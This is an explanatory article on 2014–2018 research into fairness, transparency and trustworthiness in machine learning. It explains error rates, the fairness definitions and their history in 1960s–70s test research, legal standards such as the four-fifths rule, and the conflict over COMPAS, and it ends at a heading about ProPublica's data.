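# Fairness, Transparency and Trustworthiness in AI Research in the Mid-2010s

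## The background to the three research agendas

Between about 2014 and 2018, researchers in computer science, law and the social sciences took up questions about computer programs that learn from data and help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a visit from the police or a diagnosis. Most of that work belongs to one of three research agendas: making automated decisions fair, making models understandable, and making systems trustworthy.

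Researchers on fairness asked whether such a program treats groups of people, such as men and women or Black and white defendants, equally well. They soon found that "equally well" has several precise meanings. The best-known dispute of the period, over a tool called COMPAS that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, arose from a conflict between two of these meanings. The researchers proposed definitions of fairness, developed methods for training models to satisfy them, and audited systems already on the market.

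Transparency concerned whether people could find out how a system arrived at its output. Some researchers built models simple enough for a person to read from start to finish. Others kept the complicated model and wrote a second program to explain its outputs. Lawyers were also interested, because someone a bank turns down may have a legal right to a reason, and being told that a model gave them a low score explains little.

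Trustworthiness was the most loosely defined of the three ideas. It covered whether a system still worked on inputs unlike its training data or on inputs an attacker had tampered with, whether anyone could prove limits on what it would do, and whether it gave a usable signal when it was likely to be wrong. Software engineers had asked similar questions about ordinary programs for years, under the name trustworthy computing.

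The three agendas were informal divisions, and their labels overlapped. In October 2016 the US government set out its research priorities in the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* from NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research. Fairness and transparency share a heading there, under ethics and law, and the plan's case for readable models is that people can examine them for bias. Explainability also appears under safety and security, alongside trust, defence against attacks and long-term AI safety. The dates are also approximate. The first workshop on fairness and transparency in machine learning met in December 2014. By 2018 the subject had its own conference, and *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) described its growth from a few papers a year into a major subfield.

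### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

Most of the fairness research, and much of the rest, concerned classifiers. A classifier is a program that takes facts about a case and returns a guess about something unknown, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a tissue sample contains a tumour. In the notation of *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023), the observed facts are X, the unknown outcome is Y, and the classifier is a function f that produces a guess Ŷ = f(X).

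A learning algorithm works out f from training data, which are past cases with known outcomes, such as old loans marked to show who defaulted. The developers then measure the result on test data, cases that they kept back, because a program that had merely memorised its examples would do well on the training data and badly on the test data. The ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs, split its data this way. Simonyan and Zisserman's *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) lists 1.3 million images for training, 50,000 for checking choices along the way, and 100,000 for testing, whose labels the organisers withheld.

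Many classifiers first compute a score, a number meant to rise with the likelihood of the outcome, and then flag every case above a threshold. Barocas and his co-authors use the body mass index, weight divided by the square of height, as an example of a score. Flagging everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes turns it into a classifier, though a poor one whose errors affect some people more than others, because the index runs too high for tall people. The ideal score would be P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of people with features x who have the outcome. A score is calibrated if its values match the actual rates of the outcome, so that 70% of people with a score of 0.7 have it.

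With the ideal score, the best threshold is one half if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and higher if a false alarm is worse than a miss. Choosing the threshold therefore requires a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is, which more data will not supply.

The base rate of a group is the share of its members who truly have the outcome. A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law or ethics forbids discrimination. US law also covers religion, disability and place of birth, among others. Deleting a protected attribute from the data has limited effect because other facts can reveal it. In the textbook's example, visiting the website Pinterest was slightly correlated with being female. One visit is weak evidence, but a browsing history contains many such clues, and together they can identify a person's gender fairly well.

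### Error rates in a worked case

Suppose a tool predicts reoffending for 1,000 people, of whom 500 will reoffend, a base rate of 50%. The tool flags 500 people, and 400 of them reoffend.

| | Will reoffend | Will not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags. Here that is 100 out of 500, or 20%. The false negative rate, P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1), is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool misses, which is also 100 out of 500, or 20%. The positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, which is 400 out of 500, or 80%.

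The false positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse, but they have different denominators. A defendant who would not reoffend cares about the false positive rate, which is the share of such defendants who are flagged anyway. A judge with a flagged defendant in front of her cares about the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged defendants who would reoffend.

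Raising the threshold changes all three numbers. If the same tool flags only 300 people, of whom 270 reoffend, the positive predictive value rises to 90% and the false positive rate drops to 6%, but the tool misses 230 of the 500 reoffenders, a false negative rate of 46%. Overall accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, hides most of this because it only falls from 80% to 74%. Accuracy can be very misleading when the outcome is rare. For example, a program that predicts for each person that they will not die in traffic next year is almost always right, but it is useless.

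The worked case also assumes we know who reoffended. As Chouldechova and Roth point out, the data show who was arrested, not who reoffended, and police arrest more people where they patrol more.

### Why the agendas arose when they did

For a long time, machine learning was most commonly used to place advertisements and filter spam, where mistakes do little harm. That changed within about a decade. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston reported that online lenders grew quickly after the financial crisis, and that their advocates said unconventional data and machine learning improved their credit scoring. One such firm, ZestFinance, fed its models thousands of facts about each applicant, some of them from data brokers, and found that people who fill in forms in capital letters are worse credit risks. "We don't know why. It just is," the firm's founder, Douglas Merrill, told the Los Angeles Times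 (*Some lenders are judging you on much more than finances*, 2015).

Some large employers also used software to screen job applicants. MIT Technology Review's *The Machine-Readable Workforce* (2013) describes how Xerox screened tens of thousands of call-centre applicants with software from a start-up, Evolv. Applicants took a half-hour online test, and the software compared them with a profile of the ideal worker that Evolv had drawn from the records of people in similar jobs. Past call-centre experience predicted little, but a short commute mattered a good deal, because people who live nearby are slower to quit. Xerox's head of recruiting said that staff were staying longer and performing 3 to 4 percentage points better. During the pilot, Xerox still hired some people against the software's advice. By 2013 it had stopped doing so, and its recruiters no longer looked at the résumé of anyone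 the software rated "red".

Police forces bought systems that forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. In *Stuck in a Pattern*, a study from the US policy group Upturn, Robinson and Koepke (2016) found that at least 20 of the country's 50 largest forces had used such a system and at least 11 more were considering one. Vendors kept how the systems worked secret, and early findings suggested that the systems might not make anyone safer.

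The medical examples were more hopeful. *Big Data* (2014), a White House policy review for President Obama, described a project that combined millions of readings from monitors in a neonatal intensive care unit and found early signs of infection that an experienced doctor would not catch. NITRD's plan reports that in a 2016 contest to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, the best program had an error rate of 7.5%, against 3.5% for a pathologist who examined the same images. Combining the two reduced the rate to 0.5%. (Later programs did better on the same slides.) The combined result is a good argument for using the program and also a reason to want explanations from it, since a doctor who works alongside a program has to decide when to overrule it.

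A model can be unfair without anyone intending harm. Chouldechova and Roth describe several ways this happens in ordinary training. The simplest is that a model fitted to biased records, such as arrest data, will reproduce the bias. Another comes from group size. If most students in a majority group hire tutors, sit a college entrance exam several times and report only their best result, while students in a minority group do not, the same exam score means different things in the two groups. A single classifier that minimises total error will fit the majority because there are more of them, and will make more mistakes about the minority.

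Some decisions prevent the evidence needed to check them from being collected. A parole board learns whether a prisoner would reoffend only if it releases the prisoner. Xerox had the same problem and seemingly accepted it. Once it stopped hiring applicants from the red category, it could no longer learn whether that category was accurate.

The models were also changing. A neural network is made of many small units arranged in layers, and a "deep" network has many layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the outputs match the labels. A person can inspect every weight in a deep network and still not know why it labeled a photograph "dog".

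People put up with this for the sake of accuracy, which the ImageNet contest measured. An entry got a picture wrong if its five best guesses did not include the correct label. By that measure, the winner's error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a deep network first won, and to 6.7% in 2014 (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the error fell further, to 3.57% in 2015, below the roughly 5% of a trained human, and to 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired this part of the contest because there was little left to measure.

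Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that the 2012 result also changed how researchers compare models. Researchers increasingly compared them in settings with plentiful data and computing power, where deep networks do best. Deep networks also tend to outperform other models on accuracy, but less so on robustness or interpretability. The 2016 NITRD plan described a similar trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Deep learning was opaque and had few means of explaining its results, while decision trees, which are chains of simple questions, were self-explanatory but generally less accurate.

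Neural networks caused only some of the opacity, and in lending and policing they were probably not the main cause. ZestFinance used thousands of variables and had no theory of why some of them worked. The police vendors would not show anyone their product, and even a simple formula is opaque to the person it scores if the company keeps it secret.

The worries about fairness were also older than they looked. Hutchinson and Mitchell show in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) that between 1966 and 1976 researchers on educational and employment tests wrote formal definitions of fairness between groups, and discovered that some of them were incompatible. That movement had largely disappeared by the end of the 1970s, partly because nobody could say when one definition should be preferred to another. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil recalled in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in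 big data models* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe, that when she left her job in 2011 to study questions about fairness, nobody else was considering them as far as she knew.

### The White House review of 2014

On 17 January 2014, in a speech about reforming US signals intelligence, President Obama gave his counsellor John Podesta 90 days to review how large-scale data collection was affecting the economy, government and society. The review began with privacy, but PBS reported that discrimination came up as an unexpected concern in the White House's meetings with business leaders and privacy advocates. Civil rights leaders gave the example of employers who map where applicants live and rate them accordingly. Xerox's preference for short commutes comes close to this practice, and in a segregated city a person's race can often be inferred from their address.

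The reviewers made discrimination one of their main findings, warning that data analytics could "eclipse longstanding civil rights protections" in housing, credit, employment, health and education. They feared that neutral-looking algorithms could produce a digital version of redlining, the practice in which banks drew lines around neighbourhoods, often Black ones, and refused to lend inside them. The White House (2016) quoted their phrase "encoding discrimination in automated decisions" in a further report two years later.

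The White House review pointed to a gap in the law that left some consumer scoring opaque. US credit law bars lenders from using race, gender or religion to judge creditworthiness, and it lets people find out why a lender refused them and correct errors in their file. But companies were by then selling dozens of other consumer scores, nominally for marketing, that fell outside those rules. Data brokers sorted people into segments with names like "Ethnic Second-City Strugglers". Anyone with a bad score had little chance of learning about it, let alone contesting it. The reviewers feared an "opaque decision-making environment" in which people lose their autonomy to "an impenetrable set of algorithms".

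The evidence was rather thin, and most of it was not about machine learning. The reviewers discussed two examples at length. The first was Street Bump, a Boston app that used the motion sensors in phones to find potholes. Poor and elderly people were less likely to own smartphones, so the app could have steered road repairs towards richer districts, but the city noticed in time and gave it first to road inspectors, who cover every district. The second was E-Verify, a government database for checking the right to work. A 2009 evaluation found that it initially failed to confirm 0.3% of US citizens in error, compared with 2.1% of non-citizens. The disparity in E-Verify was real and the one in Street Bump was narrowly avoided, but they stemmed from bad record matching and patchy coverage, and neither system was a classifier that had learned to discriminate. The reviewers more or less conceded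 that the evidence was limited when they asked for more research to measure the harm that scores and algorithms do. They also recommended that the federal civil rights and consumer protection agencies hire or train technical staff to detect discriminatory outcomes, and noted that the same data tools could help to prove discrimination in court or elsewhere.

Computer scientists supplied some of that research. In NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, the announcement of the December 2014 workshop, the organisers wrote that they were responding to the review's call. They asked machine learning researchers how to build classifiers that are expressive and still easy to interpret, how to test whether an existing classifier complies with a policy, and how to remove discriminatory bias without losing accuracy. Removing bias requires defining it, so they also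 asked, "What are meaningful formal fairness properties?"

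## Definitions of fairness

The workshop organisers had asked about formal fairness properties. One popular answer was already to keep the protected attribute out of the data, and researchers proposed several others. In the notation used here to compare them, A is the protected attribute, X is the other facts about a person, Y is the true outcome and Ŷ is the decision. In the loan examples, Y = 1 means that an applicant would repay and Ŷ = 1 means that the lender accepts them, so a "positive" is favourable to the applicant.

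### Leaving out the protected attribute

A program satisfies fairness through unawareness if it computes its prediction Ŷ without using the protected attribute A. The rule is easy to state and follow, and it fits one of the two main theories behind US discrimination law. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) calls these theories anticlassification and antisubordination. Unawareness satisfies anticlassification, which holds that sorting people by race or sex is itself wrong. But it may do nothing to prevent subordination, which is the wrong of keeping a disadvantaged group down, whatever facts the decision-maker looked at.

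The usual problem is proxies, facts such as a postcode that reveal the protected attribute anyway. Prince and Schwarcz, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that deleting the obvious proxies is of limited help because the program finds less obvious ones. Developers also cannot delete everything that correlates with race. Income does, for example, but a lender has good reason to ask about it. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, concedes that there is no obvious way to tell how strong a correlation must be to cause concern, or how relevant a feature must be to justify using it anyway.

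Leaving a protected attribute out of a model can create discrimination where there was none. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than other drivers and have no more accidents. If the insurer sets prices by the colour of the car and ignores race, it overcharges that group. Adding race to an ordinary linear regression corrects this, because the model then adjusts for the link between race and red cars, so that car colour measures only aggression.

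*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives a similar example from hiring. Suppose the most talented students in a minority go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the majority it is the other way round. An employer who looks for finance graduates without regard to group will pick the less talented students from the minority.

### Demographic parity and the four-fifths rule

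Demographic parity, which Dwork and her co-authors call statistical parity, is a condition on the decisions themselves:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Demographic parity requires that each group receive the favourable decision at the same rate. Proxies for group membership matter much less under this condition, because knowing the decision does not help predict a person's group. It can also be checked without records of true outcomes, which is useful where those records are biased.

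US employment law has a related but looser concept of fairness. In Griggs v. Duke Power Co., the Supreme Court stopped a power company from using intelligence tests and high school diplomas to choose whom to hire. These requirements were illegal even though they did not mention race, because both were strongly correlated with it. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact, and they call intentional discrimination disparate treatment.

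The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for discrimination at work, uses a numerical threshold for adverse impact. Under guidelines that date from 1978, the EEOC (2024) generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. An employer who hires 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.6, which is below the threshold. The threshold is only a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can also be evidence of adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not be if it is based on very few people.

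An employer whose procedure fails the test can still defend it by validating it, for instance with data showing that it predicts important elements of job performance. If an equally valid procedure has less adverse impact, the employer should use that one. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* presents disparate impact as the best legal hope for people whom data mining harms unintentionally. The validation defence makes this a modest hope, because developers train hiring models to correlate with some measure of performance. Xerox, for example, could have begun such a defence with its figures on how long its new recruits stayed.

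Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned the four-fifths rule into a test that an auditor can run without seeing the algorithm. The employer in the earlier example hires 50% of white and 30% of Black applicants. An auditor who guesses each applicant's race from the hiring decision alone, saying "white" for everyone hired and "Black" for everyone rejected, is wrong about 50% of the white applicants and 30% of the Black ones. The average of the two, called the balanced error rate, is 40%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. So decisions that break the rule always reveal some information about race, and if the employer made them from X alone, that information must have been in X.

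Let β be the share of the minority that the employer selects. Feldman and his co-authors proved that if no program can guess A from X with a balanced error rate of ½ − β/8 or less, then no decision rule based on X with that selection rate can break the four-fifths rule. The auditor therefore trains the best available predictor of A from X and measures its error. Better learning algorithms find subtler proxies for A, but they also give the auditor a better predictor. The audit is weak when β is small, because the bound is then close to ½, the error rate of random guessing. Feldman and his co-authors point out that a company could exploit this by interviewing many minority applicants whom it has no intention of hiring, which lowers β.

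For data that fail, they offered a repair that changes the features, such as test scores, until the groups' distributions match, while keeping each person's rank within their own group. After a full repair, a woman at the 90th percentile of women has the same score as a man at the 90th percentile of men. A partial repair moves the scores only part of the way and preserves more accuracy.

Developers can also act at other points. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, sort the methods by whether they come before, during or after training. Before training, developers can change the data. Besides using Feldman's repair, they can give some training cases more weight than others, or learn a new representation of each person that keeps what matters for the task and drops what reveals the group. During training, they can add a penalty for unequal outcomes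 to the quantity that the algorithm minimises. This requires control of the training process, and if the finished model may not take A as an input, it can close the gap only by using proxies for A. After training, developers can leave the model unchanged and adjust the thresholds.

Demographic parity can be a poor target, whatever method is used to achieve it. For example, a lender might have two groups of 100 loan applicants, of whom 50 in the first group and 25 in the second would repay. Accepting 40 from each group satisfies demographic parity. But even if the lender knew who would repay, it would have to accept at least 15 applicants from the second group who would default and reject at least 10 from the first who would repay.

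The definition also doesn't restrict which 40 people the lender accepts. If the lender chose carefully from the first group and at random from the second, about 30 of the second group's 40 would default. Dwork and her colleagues worried that someone might deliberately pick unqualified members of a group to build a case against the group. They mention a milder version in which firms know that auditors count minority interviews, so they interview enough minority candidates without taking much care over whom they invite.

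### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, wanted a definition that a perfect predictor would always satisfy. Demographic parity fails this test whenever base rates differ. Their main definition, equalized odds, is

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines a fairness criterion called equalized odds. A binary predictor Ŷ satisfies it with respect to a binary protected attribute A and the true outcome Y if P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1. The predictor must therefore have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in both groups.

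Equalized odds requires that, among people who would repay a loan, each group has the same chance of getting one, and that the same holds among people who would default. The groups then have equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that applies only to people who would repay (Y = 1).

In the example with 50 and 25 good risks, a lender who accepts 80% of them in each group satisfies equal opportunity. With perfect foresight, the lender makes 40 loans in the first group and 20 in the second, and nobody defaults. But the second group's acceptance rate is half the first's, far short of four-fifths. Whether that is fair depends largely on why only 25 people in the second group would repay. If the reason is that employers discriminate against that group, a lender can satisfy equal opportunity and still pass on the effects of that discrimination.

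Hardt and his colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and adjust only how the lender uses its scores. The lender needs past cases that record the score, outcome and group. For each group, the lender calculates the share of good risks and the share of bad risks it would accept at every threshold. Plotting one share against the other gives the group's ROC curve, which runs from accepting nobody to accepting everybody.

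For equal opportunity, the lender picks a target, such as approving 80% of the applicants who would repay, finds the threshold that meets it in each group, and adds up the expected cost of the mistakes. The lender repeats this for other targets and keeps the one with the lowest expected cost, which gives one fixed threshold for each group.

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because both shares have to match. If the score predicts less well for one group, that group's curve lies below the other's, and no choice of one threshold per group will bring the groups to the same point, except by accepting nobody or everybody. The lender can solve this by giving each group two thresholds, accepting everyone above the upper one, refusing everyone below the lower one, and accepting people in between at random with a fixed probability. This randomization reaches points below a group's curve, so the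 lender can make decisions about the well-predicted group as inaccurate as those about the badly predicted one.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" applies its fairness criteria to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. A person counts as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The hypothetical lender breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting, so a bad loan costs it about four and a half times as much as turning down a good one.

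| Policy | Who qualifies | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | In each group, those above the score at which 82% do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | Those above a single threshold, set the same way for everyone together | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The same share of non-defaulters in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The same share of non-defaulters, and of defaulters, in each group | 80.2% |
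| Demographic parity | The same share of each group | 69.8% |

Ignoring race cost the lender almost nothing, but it left Black people who would not have defaulted with a much harder time getting loans than white or Asian people who would not have defaulted. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage and cost the lender more than four times as much as equal opportunity. Equalized odds was expensive because the scores were most accurate for white people, and the lender had to give up that extra accuracy. Equalized odds also made loans slightly harder to get for people of every race who would not have defaulted.

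Hardt and his colleagues count part of this cost as a benefit. Compared with a race-blind policy, equal opportunity shifts the burden of the score's mistakes from the people it predicts badly to the lender, who can buy better data.

The percentages are best read as an illustration. Defaulting on any account is much more common than defaulting on a particular new loan (about 18% against 2% at the usual cut-off for prime loans), and the paper uses the more common event because it brings out the difference between its two definitions. The method also has a legal problem. The lender has to know each applicant's race and apply a different threshold to each race, but US credit law bars lenders from using race to judge creditworthiness.

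The lottery has odd results for individuals. Small and his colleagues worked through a version for Black and white borrowers, using credit scores on a much lower scale than usual. A white applicant with a score of 25 had the same 50% chance of a loan as one with 49.5, despite being 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with 24.5, who was hardly riskier than the one with 25, had no chance at all. Some Black applicants had a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant could have. Small and his colleagues replaced the fixed probability with one that rises smoothly with the score, while keeping the error rates equal.

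Hardt and his colleagues found a deeper limit to their own definitions. In one of their hypothetical cases, the most accurate score combines a person's financial record with a stand-in for race, such as the language they speak at home. In another, the most accurate score is simply income, which differs by race and directly affects repayment. The first score looks like profiling, and the second does not, or not obviously. Yet the two cases can produce the same statistics for outcome, race and score, so no test based only on those three can tell them apart. Both scores violate equalized odds. Correcting the income score means shifting it by race, which some people would call affirmative action and others discrimination. Hardt and his colleagues therefore offered their definitions as a way to find problems to investigate, not as proof that a system is fair or unfair.

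Equal error rates also carry over any bias in the label, such as the effect of police patrols on arrest records.

### Individual fairness

All of these criteria concern averages over groups. Dwork and her co-authors wanted a promise to each person, and their principle was that similar people should receive similar treatment. Formally, let M(x) be the probabilities with which a classifier assigns person x to each possible outcome. Let d(x, y) measure how different two people are for the task at hand, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1, and let D measure how different two sets of probabilities are. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of people,

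D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of a loan may differ by at most 10 percentage points. An ordinary threshold breaks this rule because two nearly identical applicants on either side of it get opposite decisions. The classifier therefore has to make its decisions partly at random.

The motivating case in "Fairness Through Awareness" was an advertising network that sorted visitors to a website into 66 groups, which a credit card company used to decide which card to show each visitor. To avoid relying on the company's good intentions, the paper proposes that the company state its loss from each possible decision about each person. A standard optimisation method (a linear program) then finds the assignment with the lowest total loss that respects the distances given by d. The company can pursue its own interests, but it cannot treat two people very differently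 if d places them close together.

Whether treating similar people alike also gives parity between groups depends on the earthmover distance between them, which is how far, on average, one would have to move the members of one group to make them match the other. If that distance is small, any classifier that treats similar people alike comes close to demographic parity. If it is large, the company has considerable freedom to treat the groups differently, and Dwork and her co-authors show how it could abuse that freedom. Suppose most of a minority but only a small part of the majority have low credit scores. A company that dislikes the minority can show a hostile advertisement to everyone with a low score. It then loses most of its minority customers and keeps most of the others, while still treating similar people alike.

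As a remedy, they proposed "fair affirmative action", which imposes demographic parity, keeps the distance rule within each group, and relaxes it between groups. It treats the strongest members of the minority much like the strongest members of the majority, even if they are some distance apart under d.

This definition depends on the similarity measure d, which somebody has to choose. Dwork and her co-authors imagined that a regulator would impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. They admitted that justifying access to such a measure was among the most challenging parts of their framework. Lecture slides from Duke University note that some d makes any given classifier fair, and that d may be harder to learn than a good classifier. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, a later version of Chouldechova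 and Roth's survey, objects that agreeing on d would already mean solving a substantial problem of fairness. For example, if a bank and a civil rights group disagree about whether two applicants with different incomes are similar, the formula does not resolve their disagreement.

Later researchers tried to avoid having to specify d in full. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) discusses a proposal to bring in a human arbiter. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) assumes that a realistic d requires human judgement, so the algorithm learns the distances for only a sample of pairs. This makes a guarantee for every pair impossible, so the paper instead requires that, for a very large number of groups, the classifier treat two groups similarly on average if they are similar on average. Other researchers required error rates to match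 across a vast collection of overlapping subgroups, such as Black women under 30. This approach needs no d, but someone still has to decide which subgroups to include.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and his colleagues compared a person with a hypothetical version of the same person, rather than measuring the distance between two people. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. They used a causal graph to work out what else would have been different if the person's group had changed. In this diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means the first influences the second.

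In the insurance example, arrows run from race to red car, from aggression to red car, and from aggression to accidents. Aggression is a background variable, which nothing else in the graph influences and which the insurer cannot observe. Writing U for all such variables, the condition is

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

A←a′ means "set A to a′ and let the consequences follow". The insurer first estimates how likely each level of aggression is from what it knows about a driver. It then changes the driver's race in the equations while leaving aggression alone. Finally, it recomputes whatever race influences, including the colour of the car, and runs the predictor again. The price changes if it is based on colour alone, which makes it unfair, but not if it is based on aggression. In general, a predictor is fair under this definition if it uses only variables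 that A does not influence.

Few observable facts about a person qualify, so the method relies on unobserved ones. Kusner and his colleagues tested it on a survey of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from college grades and scores on the law school entrance exam, the LSAT. They assumed that race and sex affect all three. One model predicted first-year grades from a hidden variable called knowledge, which they assumed influences all three and is independent of race and sex. Another used only the part of each student's college grades and LSAT score that race and sex do not predict.

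The root mean squared error was 0.873 for a model that used all the variables and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. The two fair models had errors of 0.929 (based on knowledge) and 0.918 (based on residuals), about 5 to 6% higher than the full model's. Leaving out race brought the predictions closer to counterfactual fairness with respect to race but did not achieve it. This last result assumes that the model that treats knowledge as a hidden variable is accurate.

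That is a large assumption, because many different sets of causal equations fit the same data, and Kusner and his colleagues accept that even experiments on every variable could not generally settle which set is right. In the law school model, knowledge is independent of race by construction, so the whole average gap in LSAT scores between racial groups is treated as something other than a gap in knowledge. If worse schools had left some students less prepared, the model could not represent it. The definition can also be violated by a perfect forecast. If prejudiced employers make one group more likely to lose their jobs and default, a lender who predicted every default correctly would be acting unfairly under the definition. Kusner and his colleagues regard this as a strength, since the lender would otherwise punish people for other people's prejudice, but a lender who followed the definition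 would still bear the loss from the defaults.

Another objection is that nobody can switch a person's race or assign it at random, and it is unclear what it would mean for a particular person to have had another race from birth, with a different family history and perhaps a different neighbourhood and school. Some would add that these things are part of race, not effects of it. Kusner and his colleagues reply that calling race a cause is shorthand for many more specific interventions, each of which might be possible even if all of them together are not. For instance, experimenters can change the name on a job application, and so change the race that an employer perceives.

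The reply works well for perceived race at a single moment. But counterfactual fairness usually requires a model of how race affects a person throughout life, and experiments with names on applications cannot test whether that model is correct.

### The same definitions in the 1960s and 1970s

Most of these definitions, apart from the causal one, closely resemble earlier ones from the research on educational and employment tests that followed the Civil Rights Act of 1964. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* matches the newer definitions to the earlier ones.

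| Test researcher | Criterion | Modern counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Guion, 1966 | People equally likely to succeed in a job are equally likely to get it | A special case of individual fairness |
| Darlington, 1971 | Test scores are uncorrelated with group | A weaker form of demographic parity |
| Cole, 1973 | The same share of those who would succeed is selected in each group | Equal opportunity |
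| Linn, 1973 | The same share of those selected succeeds in each group | Equal positive predictive value |
| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | Error rates are the same in each group | Equalized odds |

Some of the work in the table, by Darlington, Linn, and Petersen and Novick, was largely surveying possible criteria rather than recommending one. Guion's definition also has a version of the problem with d, since an employer can observe who succeeds after being hired but never a person's probability of success beforehand.

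Some of the older ideas have no modern equivalent. Thorndike proposed in 1971 that the number of people selected from each group should be proportional to the number who would succeed. If 50 people in one group and 25 in another would repay a loan, giving the groups 40 and 20 loans would meet his definition, even if all 20 went to people who then defaulted. The older researchers also disagreed about whether fairness is a property of a test or of how it is used. T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the company behind the SAT college entrance exam, called a test biased if its predictions for some group were consistently too high or too low. She compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias, although larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. Thorndike and Cole took the test as given and asked where to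 set the cut-off for each group, which is essentially what Hardt and his colleagues did four decades later.

In 1981, the US Employment Service adopted one such adjustment without public debate. It began to report each job-seeker's test result as a percentile within their own ethnic group. With a single cut-off on the percentiles, this "race-norming" amounts to demographic parity through group-specific thresholds, and it closely resembles Feldman's repair of the data. It became very controversial, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. An American employer who wanted to adjust hiring scores by race would face that ban even if the method were mathematically sound.

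In 2001, Cole wrote that test-fairness research had produced no statistic that could show unambiguously whether a test question was fair. By the mid-1970s, several of her colleagues had concluded that each fairness criterion contained a value judgement, which needed to be argued for openly.

### Which definitions are in use in 2025 and 2026

The group definitions seem to have lasted best, probably because anyone with a table of decisions, outcomes and group labels can compute them. Feldman's repair is still available in AIF360, an open-source toolkit for reducing bias. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standard information sheets on such methods, notes that the AIF360 version handles only attributes with two values, which makes it awkward to use for race. Equalized odds remains a standard target, and 2024 work by Small and colleagues builds directly on the 2016 thresholds.

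Individual fairness is now found mostly in research, often as a second condition that a method should meet alongside group fairness. Counterfactual fairness is also still a research topic. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) develops a formal logic for checking it, with the example of whether a loan applicant would have had the same chances if he had been a woman. Changing only the gender field in his file would not answer this, because gender influences other facts in the file.

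The four-fifths rule also faces political opposition. In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional insofar as they contemplate liability for disparate effects alone. The Labor Department then dropped its own version, which covered federal contractors. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that on 16 October the EEOC sent a final rule for review, planned for January 2027, that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the guidelines, probably including the four-fifths rule. Disparate impact rests on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which the EEOC cannot repeal. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue under it, while employers would lose the protection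 they got from validating a test under the guidelines.

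## Why common fairness criteria conflict

In 2016 a dispute over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) led researchers to prove that, in most realistic cases, some of these definitions cannot be satisfied together. COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now Equivant), turns a defendant's answers to a questionnaire about prior arrests, family and friends, work, housing and drug use into risk scores from 1 to 10. The questionnaire does not ask about race. Courts across the United States have used the scores in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole.

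### ProPublica's data from Broward County

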